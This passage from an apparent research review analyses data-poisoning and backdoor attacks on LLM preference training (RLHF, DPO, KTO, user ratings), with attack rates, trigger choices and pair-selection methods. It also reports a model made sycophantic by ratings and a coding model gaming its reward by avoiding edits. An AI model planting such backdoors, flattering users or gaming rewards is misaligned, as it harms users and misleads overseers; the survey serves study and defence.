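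Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Guessing would score 50%, and a reward model that reversed all its usual judgements would score about 25%. The 0.5% attack therefore produced only a weak preference for harmful answers, while the 5% attack reversed nearly all the judgements. Accuracy without the trigger held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

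Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, including one a single token long, and got similar results. Poisoning the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness gave mixed results. For the 7B model, accuracy on triggered prompts was 49.1% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, which is worse for the attacker than poisoning random pairs, but 29.0% at a 3% rate, which is better.

### Why reinforcement learning resists

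Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO. The policies answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The researchers then removed the trigger from the prompts and used a clean reward model to score the answers. The backdoor appeared in both policies at a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times the rate that had disrupted the reward models, and was stronger at 10%.

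The difference arises partly because the policy has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it. One pass through the data includes 212 triggered prompts at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 2,126 at 5%. If the policy at first gave harmful answers to 2% of these prompts, it would write about four at the lower rate and 43 at the higher rate.

The reward model is also inconsistent at low poisoning rates. At 0.5%, the 7B reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered test pairs and the safer one higher in 42.5%, so much of its influence on the policy would cancel out. At 5%, the split was 71.8% to 28.2%, a margin about three times as large. The policy also sees ten times as many triggered prompts at 5%, so the net push toward harmful answers is roughly 30 times as strong. This estimate leaves out the size of the score gaps, which also grew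 with the poisoning rate.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, and that this tolerance may protect it from poisoning. This seems less convincing as an explanation for the second stage, because it is the reward model that trains on the disputed labels, and it was easy to corrupt.

Two changes made the attack work at a 3% poisoning rate:

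- **A second pass of PPO.** The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts in total (2,552 against 2,126). The share of poisoned prompts therefore seems to matter more than their number.
- **A narrow topic.** Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder. The trigger then worked well on that topic but had a limited effect on others.

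The 5% threshold also depends on the developer using the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, as Anthropic did. With fresh prompts, the policy would almost never see the trigger during reinforcement learning and would have little chance to learn from it. Rando and Tramèr assumed reused prompts throughout, so their results don't show how well the attack would work with fresh prompts.

Reinforcement learning made the attack harder, but when the attack succeeded, the backdoor was more general. Models trained only to imitate the poisoned winning answers didn't acquire a backdoor that worked on new prompts, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. After PPO at the same rates, the trigger caused harmful answers on prompts and topics that hadn't appeared in training.

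Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker. If 40 annotators shared the work equally, two could supply that much data, but they would have to add the trigger to every prompt and mislabel every pair. If the trigger were a fixed string, a search for repeated prompt endings would easily find it. The harmful prompts by themselves would not look suspicious, because developers ask annotators to write them.

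The policies' average safety score on prompts without the trigger didn't fall, but this may overstate how normal the policies seemed. In some of the printed samples, policies trained with 10% poisoned data answered trigger-free prompts with only an ellipsis. A reward model that measures only harm could score such an answer well, but a user would notice something was wrong.

### Making answers longer

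Many annotators can only rank answers, not edit prompts. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called RankPoison that only flips labels. It is meant to make answers longer, which raises costs for users who pay by length, without making the model noticeably less safe.

RankPoison chooses which labels to flip in three steps. It first finds pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one, since flipping their labels rewards longer answers. It then keeps the pairs whose two answers get the closest scores from a clean reward model, up to a quarter of the dataset. Flipping such close pairs should do little damage to the safety training. Finally, it flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length, until it has changed 5% of the whole dataset.

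Wang and colleagues tested the RankPoison attack on LLaMA-7B, using PKU-SafeRLHF and PPO. The attack raised the average answer length from 63 tokens to 86, and 73.1% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. Flipping a random 5% from the pairs in which the shorter answer had won raised the average to 74 tokens, with 57.1% of answers longer. The random flips increased the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

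The second step limits the attack's strength to keep it hidden. Without this step, answers averaged 116 tokens, but 16.7% of them were harmful. RankPoison didn't work at a 1% poisoning rate and needed at least 3%. Wang and colleagues also used it for a different goal, flipping labels to favour exclamation marks, and the measured frequency of these marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

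In a backdoor version, they flipped labels only on questions that began with a common question word. Wang and colleagues report the following results for questions with and without this trigger:

| | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, clean training | 65 tokens | 62 tokens |
| Average length, RankPoison | 81 tokens | 71 tokens |
| Answers longer than after clean training | 70.2% | 54.4% |
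| Harmful answers, clean training | 1.9% | 8.5% |
| Harmful answers, RankPoison | 2.6% | 14.3% |

Answers got 24% longer with the trigger and 14% longer without it, so the trigger strengthened the behaviour but wasn't needed for it. An ordinary word is harder for an annotator or a filter to spot than a strange string, but honest annotators also label many pairs that contain it, so the attacker has to compete with their labels. A preference for longer answers can also spread easily, because length means the same thing whatever the question.

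RankPoison requires more knowledge than a normal annotator has, because the attacker needs access to the whole dataset to find the best pairs. The clean reward model matters less, since the attack worked about as well when Wang and colleagues replaced it with an existing model that detects harmful text.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens an attack

Reinforcement learning can also amplify poisoned preferences. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds new preference pairs to a public dataset so that the model will praise or criticise a chosen target. The six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The attack uses no trigger, so it aims to change the model's answers for everyone.

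Baumgärtner and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write answers that resembled the original winners but mentioned the target with the desired sentiment. At least half of the added pairs ranked such an answer above an original loser. The rest taught the reward model to avoid mentions with the opposite sentiment. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to SHP (1% of its size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also put the desired answers into the data for the policy's initial fine-tuning.

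The added pairs didn't lower the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But on HH-RLHF, the share of tests in which the reward model preferred the desired mention to the original winner rose from 22% to 88%. On SHP, where the clean reward model already favoured many of PaLM 2's answers, the share rose from 65% to 90%. Length may explain part of the HH-RLHF result, because always choosing the longer answer would have picked the desired mention 77% of the time. The reward model also learned something about the targets themselves. When the researchers replaced each target's name with a similar one, the share fell from 88% to 64%.

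They then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy with best-of-N, in which the policy writes N answers to each prompt (32 here), the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. For praise of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, the policy gave the desired answer on 7.9% of test prompts after the initial fine-tuning, 55.5% after one round of best-of-N, 97.4% after two and 99.9% after three.

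A short calculation shows why this can happen so quickly. If 5% of the policy's answers mention the target, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

A reward model that always picked such an answer would put the target in about 81% of the next round's training examples. Real reward models are less consistent, so the increase is usually slower.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of desired answers rose with each round and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this measure, 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment succeeded. When the desired answers were praise, their share reached at least 95% in ten of 12 cases. Criticism was harder to produce, and in five cases the share of desired answers stayed at 3% or below.

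The results probably differ from those of the PPO experiment because of how often the policy already produces the desired behaviour. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, few prompts contained the trigger, and the policy had learned to avoid harmful answers on all the others. In Best-of-Venom, the policy could mention the target in response to any prompt, and the initial fine-tuning had taught it to do so. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the target, with the right sentiment, in more than 5.3% of its samples.

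An attack this strong would be easy to notice, because the model would praise Coca-Cola in answers to unrelated questions. To avoid this, an attacker would need to limit the praise to relevant prompts, which Baumgärtner and colleagues leave to future work. They also found that a clean reward model selected few of the answers the attacker wanted until those made up most of the policy's answers. Training the reward model and the initial policy on data from different sources would therefore make the attack harder.

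### How few poisoned pairs does DPO need?

The best-known figure for DPO, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They used the same Anthropic data and the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr, adding a trigger to the end of the prompt and swapping the label. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

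The 0.5% figure applies only if the attacker chooses the pairs carefully. The attacker first trains a DPO model on the clean data, then uses it to give every pair the score

β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)), where A is the winner.

The attacker poisons the pairs with the highest scores, which are those where the clean model most strongly favours the right answer. RankPoison does nearly the opposite. It flips close pairs to leave safety intact, whereas the attacker here wants to reverse the safety training.

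The table shows results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The reward drop is how much lower a clean reward model scores the answers when the prompt contains the trigger, so a larger drop means a stronger backdoor.

| Poisoned share | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs | Reward drop, random pairs | Reward drop, chosen pairs |
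|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

When pairs were poisoned at random, the backdoor became clear only at about 4% to 5% poisoned data, roughly the threshold that Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. With deliberately selected pairs, 0.5% was enough to match the GPT-4 rating for random poisoning at 4%, though the reward drop was smaller. Longer training also strengthened the backdoor. After two passes through the data instead of five, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09 with selected pairs and 1.99 with random ones. A lower β, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, also made the backdoor stronger.

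A single threshold of 0.5% doesn't hold for the other models either. For Mistral after five passes, the reward drop was 1.62 with 0.5% chosen pairs and 3.57 with 5% random pairs. With 1% chosen pairs, the drop was 4.57, so Mistral's threshold seems closer to 1%. For Gemma, 0.5% chosen pairs produced about half the drop of 4% random pairs. Choosing the pairs clearly helps the attacker on all three models, but by different amounts.

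The attacker also needs the full dataset and a good copy of the target model. The highest-scoring pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An annotator who sees only their own pairs and doesn't know the model would have to choose pairs almost at random.

Flipping labels without adding a trigger was much less effective. On Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, carefully chosen, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. This fits the earlier point about outvoting annotators, since without a trigger the false labels contradict honest labels on the same kind of prompt.

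### Learning the preference without showing the behaviour

A more recent test suggests that a model can learn poisoned preferences almost perfectly and still rarely act on them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who publish training data that plants a backdoor and also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data.

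Most of their experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the attacker's answers. In these experiments, the attack produced the desired behaviour on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. In a smaller experiment published in October 2026, they tested DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a training procedure adapted from PoisonBench, a benchmark for attacks on preference data.

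The trigger was a topic instead of a string. The model was supposed to volunteer a negative opinion of the topic whenever a prompt was about it. Each poisoned pair ranked an answer that included such an opinion above one that gave similar information without it. These pairs made up 10% of the preference data, and training made one pass over the data.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before | 6.5% | 1.3% |
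| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, after | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New triggered prompts with the desired behaviour, before | 1% | 1% |
| New triggered prompts with the desired behaviour, after | 30% | 7% |

Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because DPO focuses on relative probabilities. Suppose a model gives the negative answer in a training pair a probability of 1 in a million and the neutral answer 10 in a million. If training changes these to 0.5 and 0.1 in a million, the negative answer becomes five times as likely as the neutral one, but only half as likely as it was before training. Almost all of the probability is still on other answers, which don't enter the loss for that pair.

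The data would still look useful to a developer. Qwen's score on a helpfulness test rose from 58.2% to 76.5% after the poisoned training, while Pythia's rose by one point.

The first measure in the table is based on how the model ranks given answers to training prompts, while the second is based on the answers it writes to new prompts. The low rates could mean that the preference didn't carry over to new prompts, or that it did but rarely affected what the model wrote. Having the models rank given answers to new prompts would help separate these explanations. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the difference between Pythia and Qwen may partly be chance.

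### Is DPO really the weaker method?

The figures of 0.5% for DPO and 4% or 5% for PPO assume different kinds of attacker. The DPO figure assumes an attacker who has trained a clean copy of the model and chosen the best pairs to poison, while the PPO figure comes from random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues found similar results for the two methods when both had random poisoning and two passes of training. But they tested at a 10% poisoning rate, where both methods were already vulnerable, so the comparison can't show whether one has a slightly lower threshold.

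Carefully choosing which pairs to poison may help an attacker less against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it, since an attacker who picks pairs that strongly affect the reward model doesn't control how the policy responds. Rando and Tramèr's mixed results from choosing the most harmful pairs fit this view. But none of these experiments optimised the choice of pairs for the whole PPO process, which Pathmanathan and colleagues leave to future work. A selection method that did so might reduce PPO's apparent advantage.

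The BenchDoor result doesn't settle the question either. Its trigger was a broad topic and the behaviour the attacker wanted was an unrequested opinion, whereas the other DPO experiment used a fixed string and measured how harmful the answers were. Wu, Hong and colleagues also didn't run the same attack with PPO, so we can't tell from the rates of 30% and 7% which method is safer.

The evidence suggests that RLHF and DPO have similar thresholds, around 5%, for an attacker who knows little about the model. DPO seems more vulnerable to an attacker with access to the full dataset and the model. A developer using RLHF can also get some protection by running reinforcement learning on fresh prompts that don't contain the trigger, whereas DPO trains the policy on the poisoned prompts themselves.

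The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls DPO surprisingly susceptible to preference poisoning. That judgement is based on the study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. The report also describes research in which the effects of poisoned pre-training data survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A simple attack meant to make the model unusable persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Developers therefore can't rely on clean preference labels to remove a backdoor that entered the model earlier.

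## Can ordinary users poison a model through their ratings?

In a simulated rating system, an attacker with only an ordinary user's access changed how a small chatbot answered other people's questions. Such a user can only write prompts and rate the model's responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas the attackers in the backdoor experiments could edit prompts in a dataset or add their own preference pairs.

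### What companies do with ratings

The attack requires a company that trains on its users' ratings, and several large ones reserve the right to do so. Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its help article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When people who have turned off saved activity send Google feedback, it includes the last 24 hours of their chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained staff review this material, and Google uses it to improve its machine learning.

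According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. The company removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but a developer who sees only the unlinked ratings can't tell whether hundreds of similar ones came from a single account. Any check for that has to happen before the link is removed.

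On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. That data includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub and OpenAI exclude business customers' data from training by default, but Anthropic may train on conversations that users of its commercial products rate.

These companies don't disclose how much weight they give ratings in training, or whether a thumbs-up becomes a training label. A company could use ratings only to find bad answers for paid annotators to correct.

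Two other companies have described their methods in more detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Meta used a million answers, of which 100,000 had received that reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to a coding model into rewards. Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

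Users give a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Someone who gave 100 Love reactions would give as many as ordinary users do across about 100,000 messages, so a determined user could have far more influence than a typical one.

### Rewarding the model's own false answers

*LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 MIT study, tests an attacker who chooses the prompts and ratings while the model writes every answer. To turn a false statement into a training example, the attacker must first get the model to write it.

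The attacker does this with a contrived prompt, to which the model sometimes responds with the false claim and sometimes with an ordinary answer. They then upvote the false answers and downvote the ordinary ones. The model's answers need to vary for this to work well. If the false answer has probability p, the attacker gets to upvote it in a share p of attempts. In a simple case with only two possible answers, each upvote raises the log-odds of the false one with a strength proportional to 1 − p, because training has less left to change when an answer is already likely. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

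p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5 and about five times smaller at p = 0.05.

With their contrived prompts, the researchers got fairly close to an even split. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time, Zephyr-7B 68%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 43%. The researchers didn't train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a much stronger model will also write the false answers when prompted this way.

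Other users will never type the contrived prompt, so the attack succeeds only if training on it also changes the model's answers to plain questions. This can happen because the same weights produce the answers to both. In the experiments, the effect was stronger when the contrived prompt also contained the targeted question.

### False facts, fake news and insecure code

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, the loss designed for ratings of single responses. They used 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and stood in for the ratings of ordinary users. The researchers also checked their findings on Qwen 2.5-7B.

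The first experiment tested an attacker who had direct access to the training data and could write the false answers. The trained model chose the false claim on 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in its answers to 93% of open questions. These figures are an upper bound, because a user has far less access.

With a user's access, the results were weaker and depended heavily on the type of question:

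| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51–65% | Model gave its usual answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model gave its usual answers |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |

The multiple-choice questions about the animal offered two options, so random guessing would pick the false claim 50% of the time. At 51%, the model had gone from almost always rejecting the claim to choosing at random. The higher figure, 65%, came from prompts that included the target question and shows a real but modest preference for the claim. The rate for financial news started at 34% because small models often make things up when asked about ambiguous financial events.

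The false facts and fake news had almost no effect on answers to open questions, even when the researchers increased the dataset to 5,000 examples and the poisoned share to 40%. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers. With direct access to the data, 200 examples had been enough to produce it in 93%. The model can evidently learn such facts from this many examples, so the attack seems to be limited by how poorly the learning carries over from the contrived prompt to ordinary questions.

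The insecure code did carry over. The attacker promoted code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website, which could let someone intercept the data. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it repeat a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a coding assistant's output is a more realistic target than a chatbot's knowledge of the news. A programmer may also overlook the missing check, because the code still works.

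A general knowledge test wouldn't have revealed any of these attacks, since the models' scores barely changed. The attack was much weaker with DPO, although the researchers call the effects comparable to those with KTO. They report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. Even if the 11% is an increase over the original 5%, the result is far below the 51% to 65% they got with KTO.

### Would it work on a large service?

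A poisoning rate of 10% is very high for a single user, since it would take 100,000 poisoned examples in a dataset the size of Meta's. The researchers therefore also tested the fake financial news attack with more ordinary feedback mixed in. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers found that success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so can't cancel them, as in the vaccine example. UltraFeedback covers general questions and probably had few ratings that contradicted the fake news. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market, and some would downvote an invented crash.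 An attacker might do better with an obscure subject that hardly anyone else rates.

The dilution test was still much smaller in scale than a large service. About 1% of its data was poisoned, whereas 200 poisoned examples in a million would be 0.02%, 50 times less. The main dilution result also comes from multiple-choice questions, where the false claim had a starting rate of 34%, rather than the open questions people usually ask a chatbot.

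The simulated training process was also simpler than a commercial one. A program built the poisoned examples from prepared prompts and answers to imitate the records a real attacker would leave. The researchers then trained the model directly on the ratings, without filtering or a separate reward for safety. They acknowledge that both models were small and open, and that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. They told major providers about the attack.

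Meta's system shows how other parts of training might limit the damage. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. The model trained on ratings had a weight of at most 0.3, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A false rating would also affect the policy only through the reward model.

At Meta, Han and colleagues tried to remove examples that taught the reward model to penalise appropriate refusals, but this helped only slightly. They decided against major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. That reward might counter ratings that favour dangerous answers, but it probably wouldn't penalise a false claim about a company's earnings.

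Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues report that the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches. Large batches would make it harder for one user to visibly affect the model, unless that user rated something nobody else did. Cursor's tests could still miss such a narrow change.

Together, the experiments make this attack plausible against a small model trained directly on unfiltered ratings. A single user would probably find it much harder to change a large commercial chatbot, but the dilution results mean that many honest ratings alone aren't enough protection.

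### When honest ratings change a model

Ratings can also make a model worse when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

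A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that went into the same update:

- **Ratings.** The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.
- **Memory and newer data.** The update also included changes to how the model used memory and to the freshness of its training data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It didn't describe a specific effect of the newer data.
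- **The balance between rewards.** Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that in combination they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. Its account therefore supports the claim that ratings contributed, but not that they were the main cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the wider evidence, including an OpenAI report, as mostly observational. It is often unclear whether a model becomes more sycophantic because of the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

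The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results. When a developer uses ratings both to train a model and to judge whether it has improved, a bias in the ratings will make the biased model look better.

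By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

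No single user could have caused this shift by rating answers. It happened because many people's ratings leaned the same way, so it was systematic bias rather than poisoning. People noticed it within days because it affected conversations on every subject. A single planted claim would be much harder to spot.

Meta's experiment is cleaner evidence that ratings alone can change a model's behaviour. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

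| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 9.7% increase is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%), but the 28% increase is much larger than chance would explain. Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore learned to favour goodbyes, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

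Cursor found a similar problem with signals from its users. Its coding model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not code the model hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes by giving Love reactions less weight, but they consider it an open problem to prevent such behaviour completely.

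## Does poisoning get harder as models and datasets grow?

Larger models are usually trained on more data, and both the size and the data could affect a poisoning attack. A larger model might be more or less vulnerable to the poisoned examples than a small one, and the extra clean data might dilute them.

Dilution matters most to an attacker who can supply only a limited number of examples. Suppose 250 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data, are enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 10,000 examples. In a dataset of a million, the attacker would need 25,000 poisoned examples if success depends on their share of the data, but still only 250 if it depends on their number. One annotator could plausibly produce 250, but probably not 25,000.

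### Model size in preference training

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each one with DPO on poisoned preference pairs whose prompts ended with a trigger sentence. The benchmark has eight scenarios, four for each of two types of attack:

- **Content injection.** The attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration when the trigger appears. A language model rewrote winning answers to include the target, and these pairs made up 3% of HH-RLHF.
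- **Alignment deterioration.** The attacker wants the triggered model to become less helpful, truthful, honest or good at following instructions. Fu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 5% of UltraFeedback pairs. They chose pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in the targeted quality.

The table gives averages over the four scenarios of each type. A reward model scored the answers on four qualities, and the clean models' averages on these ranged from about 40 to 74 points.

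| Model | Rise in answers that mention the target (percentage points) | Drop in quality score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5, 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5, 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed influence. This fits their results for content injection, where larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly easier to attack but larger Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 models were harder. Alignment deterioration was more consistent, with larger models losing more quality in all six families that had more than one size. Higher clean scores don't fully explain this, because Qwen-2.5 also lost a larger share of its clean score at 14B (44%) than at 0.5B (35%).

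The choice of trigger may matter more than the size of the model. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B, the increase in Tesla mentions ranged from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that fit poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best. A model that looks robust in the table might therefore be robust only to the trigger used there.

### Poisoning rate, new triggers and defences

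Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% of HH-RLHF, or from about 16 pairs to 8,000. They report a log-linear relation between the rate r, written as a fraction, and the frequency f with which the model mentions the target. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B it is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

If these are natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. This fit explains 97% of the variation, and the other five reported fits explain between 71% and 99%.

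Fu and colleagues infer that even a very small amount of poison can change a model dramatically. The equation gives little support to this claim, because it implies that poisoning 0.1% of the data would make Tesla mentions only about 15% more frequent. This kind of fit also can't hold at every rate, since the line for Trump in the same model passes 100% at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share rose together, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

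The backdoors also worked with some triggers that weren't in the training data. In one test, every prompt stated the current year. The poisoned pairs used 2024 and 2025, and the clean ones used 2022 and 2023. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, and 27 for 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which appeared in training. The model had evidently learned something like "2024 or later" rather than two separate years. Paraphrases of the main trigger sentence worked less well, lowering helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original sentence.

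Most changes to the training loss made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, the alignment deterioration attack lowered quality by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and by 27.6 to 28.6 points with three alternatives, including rDPO, which was designed for flipped labels. A fourth alternative, IPO, reduced the drop to 22.7 points. But IPO also changed the model's helpfulness more when the trigger was absent, by 21 points compared with 12 for DPO.

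Filtering the data worked better. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs that scored highest for instruction-following, the attack lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 8 points instead of 48. Screening the finished model's answers with a safety classifier had almost no effect, probably because an unhelpful answer can still be safe. Two methods of retraining the poisoned model removed nearly all the injected mentions, but one requires the developer to know the trigger and the other requires the developer to have the poisoned pairs.

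### Model size in fine-tuning and pretraining

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found a clearer trend in ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. At most 100 of each model's examples (2%) were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to speak negatively about Joe Biden, or, when the prompt gave a particular year, to write insecure code.

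Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour on average. Assuming that the regression used natural logarithms, the score of a model with ten times as many parameters rose by about 0.15 more for harmful answers and 0.09 more for political bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate for insecure code was 0.06, which could be due to chance.

Google's Gemma-2 series seemed to run against the overall trend, with larger models less susceptible to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this pattern is real at 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for bias, but only 64% for insecure code. They suggest that the smallest model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually resistant. When they left Gemma-2 out, the overall trend became statistically significant for insecure code too.

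Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a steeper rise with size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned text taught the models to run an attacker's command whenever an ordinary-looking file path appeared. All later training used clean data. After this, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string instead of a file path, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

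DPO on clean preference labels didn't remove this backdoor. The largest model's rate was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after. This is less surprising given that the DPO data consisted of general safety preferences from HH-RLHF, which don't cover running commands.

One likely reason for these trends is that larger models learn more from each example, which helps an attacker as much as a developer. Bowen and colleagues mention another possibility, that safety training is easier to undo in larger models. That could explain the harmful answers, but it doesn't explain the political bias as easily.

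### Does clean data dilute the poison?

The studies above kept the amount of clean data roughly constant. Souly, Rando and colleagues increased it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

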